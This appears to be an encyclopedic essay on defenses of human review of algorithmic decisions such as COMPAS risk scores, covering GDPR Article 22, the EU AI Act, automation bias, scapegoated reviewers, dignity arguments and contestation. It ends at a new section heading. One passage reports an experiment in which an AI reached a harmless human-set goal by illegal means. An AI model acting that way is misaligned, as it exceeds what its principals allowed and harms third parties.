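# Defenses of individual human review of algorithmic decisions against the charge of false assurance

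## What human review is, and why critics say it gives false assurance

Human review of an algorithmic decision is a person's judgement of a single machine output, such as a risk score or a refusal of credit. Judges now see risk scores when they sentence people, child welfare workers use predictive models to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use algorithms to work out who qualifies for benefits. Many legislatures have responded with a review mandate, a legal rule that requires a person to review such decisions or lets the affected individual ask for a review. Legislators hope the reviewer will correct the machine's mistakes and notice what is unusual about a case. The false-assurance critique is that reviewers do this unreliably, so the mandate makes bad systems look safe.

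A sentencing in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, shows what review can involve. The state believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge received a report that included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS scores the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten, and it rated Loomis as high risk on all three. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report included a warning that risk scores should not determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still used the scores to argue for a sentence. The judge ruled out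 probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge also counted the shooting charges against Loomis. The two consecutive sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

The judge did not have to follow the score, and he gave reasons for his decision, but he had little information he could use to question the score. COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of people who have similar histories, and does not estimate the chance that that particular defendant will offend again. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, later testified that the court did not know how the tool made the comparison, or even whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin.

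### Review beforehand and review on request

The judge in La Crosse saw the score before any decision took effect. Review can also come afterwards, when a machine has already stopped a benefit or rejected an application and the person affected asks an official to look again. An official who reviews beforehand sees every case, but may only glance at some when there are many. Review on request reaches only people who know they can ask for it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that a right to request review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it.

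Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article has several exceptions, but it requires safeguards when they apply. The most common safeguard in laws of this type is a right to have a human inspect the decision and consider changing it.

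Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization could try to escape it by having an employee rubber-stamp the machine's output, that is, approve it without independent judgement. Regulators have tried to prevent this. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, advised that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office gave similar advice on rubber-stamped decisions. In practice, then, a decision is solely automated if an organization makes it without meaningful human involvement.

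Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design and build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite available evidence that it is wrong. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Outside that case, Article 14 does not require anyone to check each output, and it gives the affected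 person no right to demand a review.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, so any claim about how it affects reviewers is a forecast. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. Article 14 will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will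 check compliance.

### Why reviewers may fail at the task

Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He defines oversight as a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, and he excludes committees and task forces. Twenty-three of the documents were proposed or enacted laws, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American risk assessments that he included because they were notably controversial, so his counts describe contested policies and are not a representative sample of all policies. He sorted the documents by what the human is supposed to do.

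Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions as the GDPR does, including versions in Kenya, Brazil and South Africa. Green considers these the weakest. A person usually already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare offices, so the restriction doesn't cover many of the most disputed systems. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the rule, at least by the letter of the law, by adding a nominal reviewer at the end of the process. The regulators' guidance on token involvement narrows this loophole, but only where somebody checks how the reviewer actually works.

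Another fourteen stress discretion, meaning authority to decide a case on its own facts when a general rule or model fits it badly. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, wrote that staff should feel free to override the computed risk where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a model to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse, stressed that supervisors keep full discretion over which reports to pursue. Reviewers override a machine when they depart from its recommendation, and discretion works as a safeguard only if they do so when the machine is wrong and not when it is right.

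The research Green reviews suggests that they do neither dependably. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and to act on its advice when other evidence contradicts it. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges err in the other direction. In several jurisdictions, they often override risk tools to detain defendants whom the tools recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green summarizes these studies without pooling their results, and the tasks differ a good deal. He also cites contrary evidence from an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the model's errors.

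The last seven documents ask for "meaningful" human input. None of them defines it, but Green identifies three requirements: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm. Judges already have the authority to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm's output have worked poorly in the experiments he cites. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and a score can also influence reviewers who are still thinking about the case. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, apparently without realizing it.

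An argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983 underlies these findings and gives the critique much of its force. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff. It then asks the same staff to check the algorithm's predictions, which is harder than making their own. If they could do that reliably, the agency might not have needed the algorithm. The argument is not quite conclusive, since a person who predicts worse on average may still have information about a particular case that the algorithm lacks, but it puts the burden of proof on those who expect review to work.

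A reviewer can correct many of a machine's errors and still increase the total number of errors. The result depends on her catch rate, which is the share of wrong machine outputs that she corrects, and her false-reversal rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% corrects 50 errors. If she also reverses 6% of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 54 errors, leaving 104 instead of the original 100. The more accurate the machine, the lower the false-reversal rate needed to cancel out a given catch rate. This calculation treats all errors as equal, which they seldom are, since jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous do different kinds of harm.

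Legislators nonetheless keep giving people this job, and the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer an explanation in *Humans in the Loop*. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", from "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". The phrase refers to the two-column lists that engineers have used to divide work between humans and machines since 1951, when Paul Fitts wrote one for air traffic control. Machines get the routine tasks and humans get the improvising. A lawmaker who thinks this way sees that algorithms are consistent but brittle and that people are flexible but erratic, and concludes that adding a person to an algorithm will add flexibility without reducing consistency.

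A lawmaker who requires human review creates a hybrid system with problems of its own. People can slow the machine down, or their biases can undo its consistency. The machine's speed may leave them no time for the contextual judgement they were included to provide, and their skills fade as it takes over the work. Crootof and colleagues accept that some combinations work well, as when teams of humans and chess programs for some time played better than either did alone. They object that legislators assume this result and pay little attention to the engineering research on how to get it.

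### How a mandate can shelter a bad system

Green argues that ineffective human review not only wastes officials' time but also helps agencies deflect objections to their algorithms. When opponents object that a proposed algorithm makes errors, treats some groups unfairly, or cannot take account of individual circumstances, the agency replies that a human makes the final decision. The objection loses its force and the agency goes ahead, although the algorithm has not changed. Allegheny County, for example, claimed that its screening model had few if any unintended adverse effects, given its workers' willingness to use their own discretion. The Austrian public employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides before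 anyone will trust it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

His longest example is the Loomis appeal. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The trial judge said at a later hearing that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It held that judges may consider such scores within limits, and that the score had not determined the sentence in this case because independent factors supported the judge's conclusion. It also wanted warnings about the tool's limitations to be included with the scores, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

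Green finds the court's reasoning circular. The justices worried that the scores might be inaccurate or biased, and they left judges to deal with this, aided by a list of warnings. But they had also praised risk tools for their reliability, so a judge who takes both messages seriously does not know what to do with a high score. The justices also worried about a machine setting someone's sentence, and they answered that a score may inform the sentence but not determine it. If that means a score may only accompany a sentence the judge would have reached anyway, Green says, there is no reason to use one, because scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences.

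How damaging this is depends on what "determinative" means. If it means that a score can never change the outcome, the score is useless. But the court may have meant only that a score must not settle the matter by itself, in which case it could still tip a close case when combined with other facts. A concurring justice on the Wisconsin Supreme Court insisted that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and complained that the majority sometimes used the two words interchangeably.

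Green's argument about proof is stronger. The only evidence that the score had made no difference was the judge's own statement, made after Loomis challenged the sentence. People tend not to notice when a score changes their reasoning, so a sincere judge could easily be mistaken. The warnings may do little to prevent this. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača that tested the Wisconsin remedy and found limited effects.

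### Who takes the blame

A reviewer also gives an institution someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure while having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to the website of EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, while the nearest human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

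Crootof and colleagues give two examples from transport. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. In 2017, ten sailors died when the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel. Its new navigation system had proved prone to errors, and the captain had switched it to manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The notice showing which station was steering the ship was in such small type that neither helmsman realized the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

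A caseworker usually has longer to disagree with the machine than a pilot, who may have only a few seconds. Green describes a case closer to administrative review, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies that had produced the system blamed the officers for a bad investigation. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and pointed out that the detective and the commanding officer had since faced discipline. The chief had earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they had not chosen the system, and the people who had chosen and sold it were blaming them.

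### Three claims that need separate answers

Green writes that the answer to these problems is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He also thinks it imprudent to reject algorithms altogether, though he would ban some uses, including police facial recognition. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in public before they use it, with evidence that any review they promise will work. He considers it an open empirical question whether better training and design could make reviewers effective, but he is pessimistic.

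Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide, and they say that they disagree with one another about the merits of machines. They ask lawmakers to specify what the reviewer is for, and they list nine possible roles. These include correcting the machine, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, carrying responsibility and slowing the process down. Some of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy.

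The critique itself contains three claims that are worth keeping apart:

- Reviewers do not improve decisions.
- Mandates lower scrutiny of the systems they cover.
- Blame moves from the institution to the reviewer.

The critics' claims rest on different evidence, so a defense of review can refute one without refuting the others. Green makes them look like a single argument by presenting the lower scrutiny as a consequence of the reviewers' failure. Suppose good studies showed that reviewers catch most machine errors and make few false reversals. That would refute the claim about decisions, but it might strengthen the claim about scrutiny. Green points out that effective quality control would make it harder to object to a system that is unjust even when it is accurate, as he believes police facial recognition is. An agency's leaders could also still leave a capable reviewer to answer for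 a system that the leaders chose.

The claim about scrutiny has the least support of the three. Establishing it would require comparing how closely legislatures, courts and the public examine algorithms with and without a mandate for human review. Green gives telling examples from Pennsylvania, Austria and Wisconsin but makes no such comparison, and an agency that points to its reviewers when criticized might have adopted the same algorithm without them. For the claim about blame, documented cases show that reviewers and operators can become scapegoats, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a mandate makes it more likely.

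Some defenses do not address the claim about decisions. Someone who holds that the state owes people a human decision need not show that the human is more accurate than the machine. They must still address scrutiny and blame, because the official who makes the decision could be signing for a system that nobody has examined, and the agency could discipline that official when the system goes wrong.

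## People are owed a decision by a person who answers for it

If a benefits agency one day had a model that its staff could not improve on, accuracy would give it no reason to keep a human reviewer. Some defenders of review would keep one anyway, because they believe that when the state takes away someone's liberty or income, it owes them a decision by a person who will answer for it. These defenders have to explain what someone loses when a machine makes the decision, if a human would have reached the same result.

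### Dignity, role reversal and duty

In European law, the usual justification is dignity. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, examines the role of dignity in data protection law on automated decisions and looks for the historical roots of today's disputes about it. A lawyer's guide, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, closely connects Article 22 with human dignity and explains that the article protects people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine decision.

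The argument has two premises. The first is that the state must treat people as persons who can give and understand reasons, and must not merely sort them. The second is that a machine that scores a woman and stops her benefit has only sorted her, because nobody has considered her. If both are true, the decision wrongs her even if she was never eligible for the benefit.

The second premise is too broad. Officials sort people by rule all the time, and a pension age does not insult those who are a day too young. Sometimes people may even prefer that nobody exercises judgement. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) give the example of drawing lots when one passenger must go overboard to save the others, which avoids any judgement about who deserves to die. So the dignity argument is strongest where a decision judges the person, for example as dishonest, dangerous or unfit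 to raise a child.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer a more specific reason, drawn from democracy. Citizens govern themselves as equals, and one can judge another without breaching that equality only if their places could be reversed. A juror may one day be a defendant, and she can look at the accused and think "there but for the grace of God". A machine has nothing comparable at stake, so even an accurate verdict from it is not an act of self-rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their main example, and they would accept robot jurors once there are robot defendants.

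It is unclear how real the possibility of role reversal must be. Jurors come from the public and live under the same criminal law as the accused, but a well-paid official who decides whether a homeless man gets a hostel place is unlikely ever to need one. A purely formal possibility does little for the homeless man, yet if the danger must be real, many human officials fail the test too. Defenders could sensibly reply that the official at least knows what it is to be cold or frightened, but that reply rests on shared vulnerability rather than the exchange of roles.

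Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracy requires role-reversibility when humans judge, but argues that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be restraint, since people who could face a harsh rule themselves have a reason not to impose it on others. A machine has no selfish interest to restrain, so its designers could perhaps secure fair treatment by other means.

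Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) had already objected in *A Right to a Human Decision* that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. This objection seems too quick. A prisoner may have no right to parole but still have a right to a board that can grant it, and a defendant might likewise have a right to a judge who is capable of mercy. But the argument from mercy applies to criminal justice, where there is a punishment to soften, and does little for someone whose bank has refused her a loan.

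Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, starts from the duties that come with particular roles. A judge has duties to the defendant in her courtroom, and a doctor to his patient, that a stranger does not have. Both must show what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people can claim because they are moral agents. Susienka argues that when a decision is grave, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. The judge must understand what the sentence will do to this defendant's life, endorse it as her own judgement and tell him so. Susienka thinks an AI system cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out the system's answer has not done it either, so the defendant loses something even if she would have chosen the same sentence.

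Who makes a decision may matter even when the outcome would be the same. If a company's software writes a letter of apology and nobody at the company reads it, nobody has apologized, however good the wording. Some official decisions are like apologies in this way. A criminal sentence condemns the offender as well as confining him, and it is hard to see how he can be condemned if no one condemns him. A calculation of housing benefit expresses much less. The claimant mostly wants the right amount of money, and if she gets it on time, she may not care who calculated it.

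Susienka also believes that officials harm themselves by handing their decisions to machines. A judge who has to apply a law to the person in front of her keeps asking whether the law is just. If she only passes on a machine's answers, she may stop asking and lose the ability to judge. This is a prediction about behavior, so it needs evidence about how judges behave, which the claim about respect does not. Judges with heavy caseloads can also apply the law mechanically without software.

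### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq considered the case for a right to a human decision and found no general justification for it. He argues that humans take part in every machine decision, because people choose a model's goal and the data that its developers train it on. Jones likewise argues that humans will always be in the loop, and that lawmakers should give more general guidance on how to design automation accountably. Huq concludes that a distinct right must require human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has classified a particular person. He then considers only decisions that a machine could plausibly make. Agencies make these decisions in large numbers and have enough past data to make good predictions, as in welfare eligibility, hiring and bail.

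Huq distrusts the word "dignity", which a 2011 survey found US Supreme Court justices using in five different senses. His main objection is that defenders assume people get more respect from a human than from a machine. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge someone in minutes, discuss her failings in front of strangers, and turn against her out of prejudice or dislike. A machine could spare her this. He notes that users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might also prefer to deal with a machine.

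This objection is strong against any claim about how people feel, and surveys of claimants could test it. It does not quite refute Susienka's claim that people can be denied recognition whether or not they mind. But it is awkward for her, because she would be insisting on a form of respect that some claimants experience as humiliation. She accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer an AI judge, and does not want to rule this out. Her argument therefore supports a waivable right to a human decision better than it supports a rule that a human must decide every case.

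The two also disagree about statistics. Susienka says that people deserve a judgement about their own case rather than a report about people like them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. The second claim goes too far, because a doctor who recommends surgery relies on what happened to other patients, and the patient would be foolish to ignore that evidence. Huq also doubts the underlying contrast, since it assumes that human decision-makers always have individual evidence and machines never do.

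Huq does allow that the kind of evidence can matter. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while her friend walks past and sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend would have formed a different belief if the screen had been another color. If courts punished people on evidence like the owner's, which would be the same whatever they had done, punishment would not deter anyone. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern and gives the individual no complaint. That is doubtful, because someone punished on such evidence can surely object on her own behalf. His stronger point is that governments mostly use these tools to predict. A human judge deciding on bail can't observe the defendant's future conduct and has to infer it, as an algorithm does.

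Huq also worries about human review's effects on other people. It uses money and staff, and reviewers may introduce new errors that fall more heavily on some groups. His example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. From 2005 the Supreme Court let judges depart from them more freely, and differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Greater disparity does not prove that the sentences got worse, because some of it could reflect real differences between offenders, although Huq doubts this. Still, it should trouble anyone who defends human judgement on grounds of equal respect, since defendants are not respected equally when some serve extra months because of the judge they happened to get.

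Huq tentatively proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. He leaves open what privacy, equality and due process would require beyond that. Such a right would answer the false-assurance critique more directly than a reviewer does, because a court would have to examine the algorithm itself, and one successful challenge could help everyone the agency assesses. The industry standard is a weak point because the companies that sell these tools would have a large say in it. The right also would not give people a person who answers for the decisions made about them. But a legislature could enact both rights, and Huq's arguments about cost concern only how widely the right to a human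 decision should apply.

The disagreement between Huq and Susienka is also narrower than it looks. Huq considers machines unsuitable, now and for the foreseeable future, for decisions with an ethical or normative element, and he thinks many questions in civil and criminal trials have one. A judge passing sentence, for example, must decide what the offender deserves as well as how likely he is to reoffend. So Huq would leave people in charge of much of what matters most to Susienka. They still disagree about prediction and routine decisions about eligibility, where the dignity argument was already weaker.

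Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, judges Article 22 more harshly. He concludes that the right has failed on every reason people have given for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, involving people before, after and "above" the loop and adding further ways to frame and contest automated decisions.

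A right can fail because it does not deliver what it guarantees, or because nobody was owed that guarantee. If organizations satisfy Article 22 with officials who change nothing, the right has failed to protect anyone's dignity, but a defender can accept this and ask for a stricter right. To defeat the moral claim, a critic has to show that a real human judgement gives people nothing they can reasonably demand. Huq comes close to showing this for mass decisions about eligibility, but not for criminal sentences.

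### The clerk who cannot help

A powerless reviewer may be worse than no reviewer. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish whether a human can influence the outcome of a particular case from whether a human appears able to, two questions that people usually treat as one. They call it "skeuomorphic humanity" when a human seems to be involved but a machine has full control. A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older technology after losing its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Their example of a person in this role is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns away a driver because his insurance card is on his phone and not on paper. The driver argues and pleads because he is talking to a person, then learns that the clerk has no authority to make exceptions.

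Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe this as a bait-and-switch. The clerk's presence calms the driver but gives him no way to appeal. By the standard of the dignity argument, this is arguably a greater insult than an openly automated decision. Both leave the decision to a fixed procedure, but the sham review also deceives the driver about this and invites him to give reasons to someone who cannot act on them. A person who believes that an official has considered her case may not look for another remedy. The public is harmed too, because voters cannot easily debate whether they accept automation in a welfare office that appears to be run by people. This gives some support to the critics' claim that requiring human review reduces scrutiny, at least where the review is a sham.

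A person's presence can still have some value even if that person has no power to decide. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss a hospital where a doctor used a video link on a robot's screen to tell a patient that he was dying. The patient's family was outraged by the way the doctor delivered the prognosis, even though a human had made it. By the same reasoning, an official shows a claimant some respect by sitting down with her, telling her plainly that a machine decided her case and explaining where she can appeal. But he has not reviewed anything, and the agency should not say that he has.

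So the defense supports human review only when the review is real. Under the European regulators' guidance on Article 22, the reviewer must at least have the authority and competence to change the decision. Susienka also requires the decision-maker to endorse the result as her own. A judge who sees a risk score can do this, just as she can adopt a probation officer's recommendation after thinking about it. But it is doubtful that she can if the score has already shaped her view of the defendant without her noticing, as may have happened to the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis.

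Review on request only partly fits this defense. It lets everyone insist on a human reviewer, which may be enough for those who want to protect people from becoming mere objects, but not for Susienka, because a judge has a duty to a defendant whether or not the defendant asks her to perform it.

Real review is also expensive. An agency that makes a million decisions a year cannot have somebody weigh what each one means for a person's life, and if it promises to, it will probably end up with clerks like the one at the motor vehicle office. A defender who takes dignity seriously should therefore ask for human decisions in fewer places and accept open automation elsewhere. Susienka would let the public choose which decisions to keep for humans, and she expects it would choose those about liberty, health and relationships.

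### An answerable person or a scapegoat

Defenders want someone who will answer for the decision. Critics reply that this person will become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not control. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warned that people who supervise these systems may be reluctant to intervene and end up "soaking up fault" for developers and organizations. Partly for this reason, Susienka doubts that a power to override the machine is enough to protect dignity.

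The reply to the critics depends on what "answering for" a decision means. It can mean explaining the decision to the claimant and accepting it as one's own, or it can mean losing a job, paying damages or going to prison over a failure. The dignity arguments require only that the caseworker explain her decision and accept it as hers. They don't justify penalizing her for a fault in software that her managers bought.

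Whether she is an answerable official or a scapegoat depends on facts about her job that an outsider could check:

- She can change the outcome, and her managers do not penalize her for doing so.
- She has time to consider the case.
- She can see the evidence in the case, and she knows how the system tends to go wrong.
- Her employer is liable for the harm the system does, and cannot escape by pointing out that she approved the decision.

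The reviewer had no fair chance to prevent the harm without authority, time and information, and her employer has little reason to provide them unless it is liable.

Boeing blamed the pilots for the two 737 Max crashes. The pilots appeared to be in control and, as Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note, tried to override the software, but they had too little time and too little information about the system. They were scapegoats by any reasonable standard, although it took a major investigation to establish this. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal of benefits is unlikely to get such an investigation.

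The Detroit police officers who arrested a man on a false facial recognition match are a harder case. They had the authority to investigate further, so some of the blame was fair, but the chief who blamed them already knew how unreliable the system was. Officers can deserve discipline even when their superiors use it to avoid blame themselves.

Reviewers may lack influence even when their job description gives them plenty. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors mostly felt free to do the work in their own way, but they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything, and the lecturer used it to update the assistant only once. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating but did not remove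 the tutors' doubt. A study of eight tutors in a low-stakes course cannot show how common this problem is among officials, but it suggests checking whether a reviewer's objections have any effect before blaming her.

Experiments show that people sometimes blame a machine rather than the nearest human. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of interactions between humans and autonomous machines, in which participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human set a harmless goal and an AI pursued it by illegal means. Participants blamed the AI more than the human and rated it as more of a cause of the harm.

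These results count against a simple version of the crumple-zone charge, but they come from settings unlike a benefits office. The human in the 2026 scenario only set a goal, whereas a reviewer's job is to catch the mistake, so people may expect more of her. The trade-off that Meier and colleagues found could also work against her. If the public sees that a reviewer broke a rule, it may put less blame on the machine, and perhaps on those who bought it. Blaming the machine does little for the victim, since a machine cannot pay compensation. And a caseworker's managers usually decide whether to discipline her, and they have more to lose than participants in an experiment.

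Employer liability is therefore the most important of the four conditions, and the one that mandates for human review are least likely to secure by themselves. The guidance on Article 22 at least makes the organization that controls the data, not the reviewer, responsible for ensuring meaningful review. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws still fall short on the quality of oversight and on how reviewers fit into an organization's governance. A legislature could go further by making an agency liable for wrongful decisions whether or not a reviewer had approved them, and by protecting reviewers who override the machine in good faith. The agency would then gain nothing in court by pointing to a reviewer. It would also have a financial reason to keep reviewers only where they reduce errors, so anyone who wants a human decision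 for the sake of dignity would still need a mandate.

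## People need someone to contest a decision with

Suppose a benefits system stops a man's payments because a large deposit appeared in his bank account. The money was an insurance payout, which officials must ignore under the rules, but the system's data doesn't show where it came from. An official who checks the decision against the same data will find nothing wrong with it, however careful she is. The man could quickly explain the deposit to her if he had the chance.

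Contestation means challenging a decision with reasons and evidence before someone who can change it. It gives defenders of human review a separate argument, based on what the affected person can add. The dignity argument holds that the state owes that person a human decision even if they have nothing to say. In quality control, a reviewer looks for mistakes in what the machine did with its data, so Bainbridge's objection applies that people cannot easily check a machine that outperforms them. The objection is weaker against contestation, because the affected person can give the reviewer information the machine did not have.

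American law protects this kind of challenge through due process, which requires government agencies to give people notice and an opportunity to be heard. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that automation had damaged these protections in ways that twentieth-century procedures could not repair. People who do not know the case against them cannot prepare an answer, and Citron observed that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is infallible. Programmers also alter legal rules when they turn them into code, so a claimant can lose under a rule that no legislature passed.

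Citron also criticized the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure an agency must provide, which weighs the cost of extra procedure against its benefits. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to work out why a system refused a woman $2,000. That would be far too much to spend on her case alone. If the same fault had affected a thousand people, the expense would come to $50 each, but a court looking at one claim might not count the other 999.

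Citron is an awkward ally for defenders of review because she shares much of the critics' diagnosis and part of her remedy is institutional. She wants officials to investigate the quality of the automated systems themselves, and thinks these investigations can partly replace adversarial hearings where automation has made hearings ineffective.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to the system-wide rules that recent American proposals have favored. An audit could find that the benefits system misreads insurance payouts in general, but not that this particular man had received one. His challenge might also help the auditors, because disputing one decision can uncover an error that affects many others, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out.

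### What a working challenge needs

People can contest a decision only if they know there is something to challenge. A letter stopping someone's payments makes that clear, but a job applicant rejected by a screening tool may hear only that the employer preferred other candidates. Proper notice would tell her that the employer used the tool, where she can object, and by when.

People also need reasons specific enough to answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) pointed out that the GDPR did not explicitly link a right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision, so an organization might accept the right to contest but deny the right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since made that harder, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According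 to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. A truthful explanation can still be too vague for that. If the operator tells her only that her payment history counted against her, she does not know which payment to dispute or which receipt to look for.

A person who contests a decision must be able to add evidence. It may correct the data, for example by showing that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, or it may raise something the system has no field for. The kind of evidence affects whether the person needs a human reviewer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* notes that if people can use the right to contest separately from the right to human intervention, an organization could answer a challenge with a new decision that involves no human. That may be the best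 response to a debt in the wrong name, because the software can recalculate the score in seconds. It is less satisfactory when a woman asks an agency to excuse a deadline she missed while her child was in the hospital, because somebody has to decide whether her reason is good enough.

A person who writes to an agency to contest a decision is asking it to depart from its own procedure. She needs someone with the authority to do that, whom she can question and who must defend a refusal. Defenders of human review should rely on this need and cannot rely on a machine's inability to understand her, since current language models can read her letter and give a sensible answer. An agency could give a model the authority, but the model could not answer for a refusal as an official can. Contestation by itself therefore shows only that people need a hearing, and the claim that they need a human one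 depends on the earlier argument about answerability.

None of this helps if the reviewer, like the clerk at the motor vehicle office, cannot change the result. Even a reviewer who can change it may lack a reason to, particularly if she works for the organization that made the decision. Automatic outside review is a possible remedy. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public insurance program that mainly serves older people, an insurer that rejects an appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at their own denials first. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), a study by a health policy organization, found that large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the denials that people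 appealed in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% in two insurance markets without automatic outside review. The markets also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Courts ask what the human did

Green argues that a nominal reviewer can satisfy the letter of the law. Courts in Amsterdam and Luxembourg have since tested that point in deciding how much a human must contribute.

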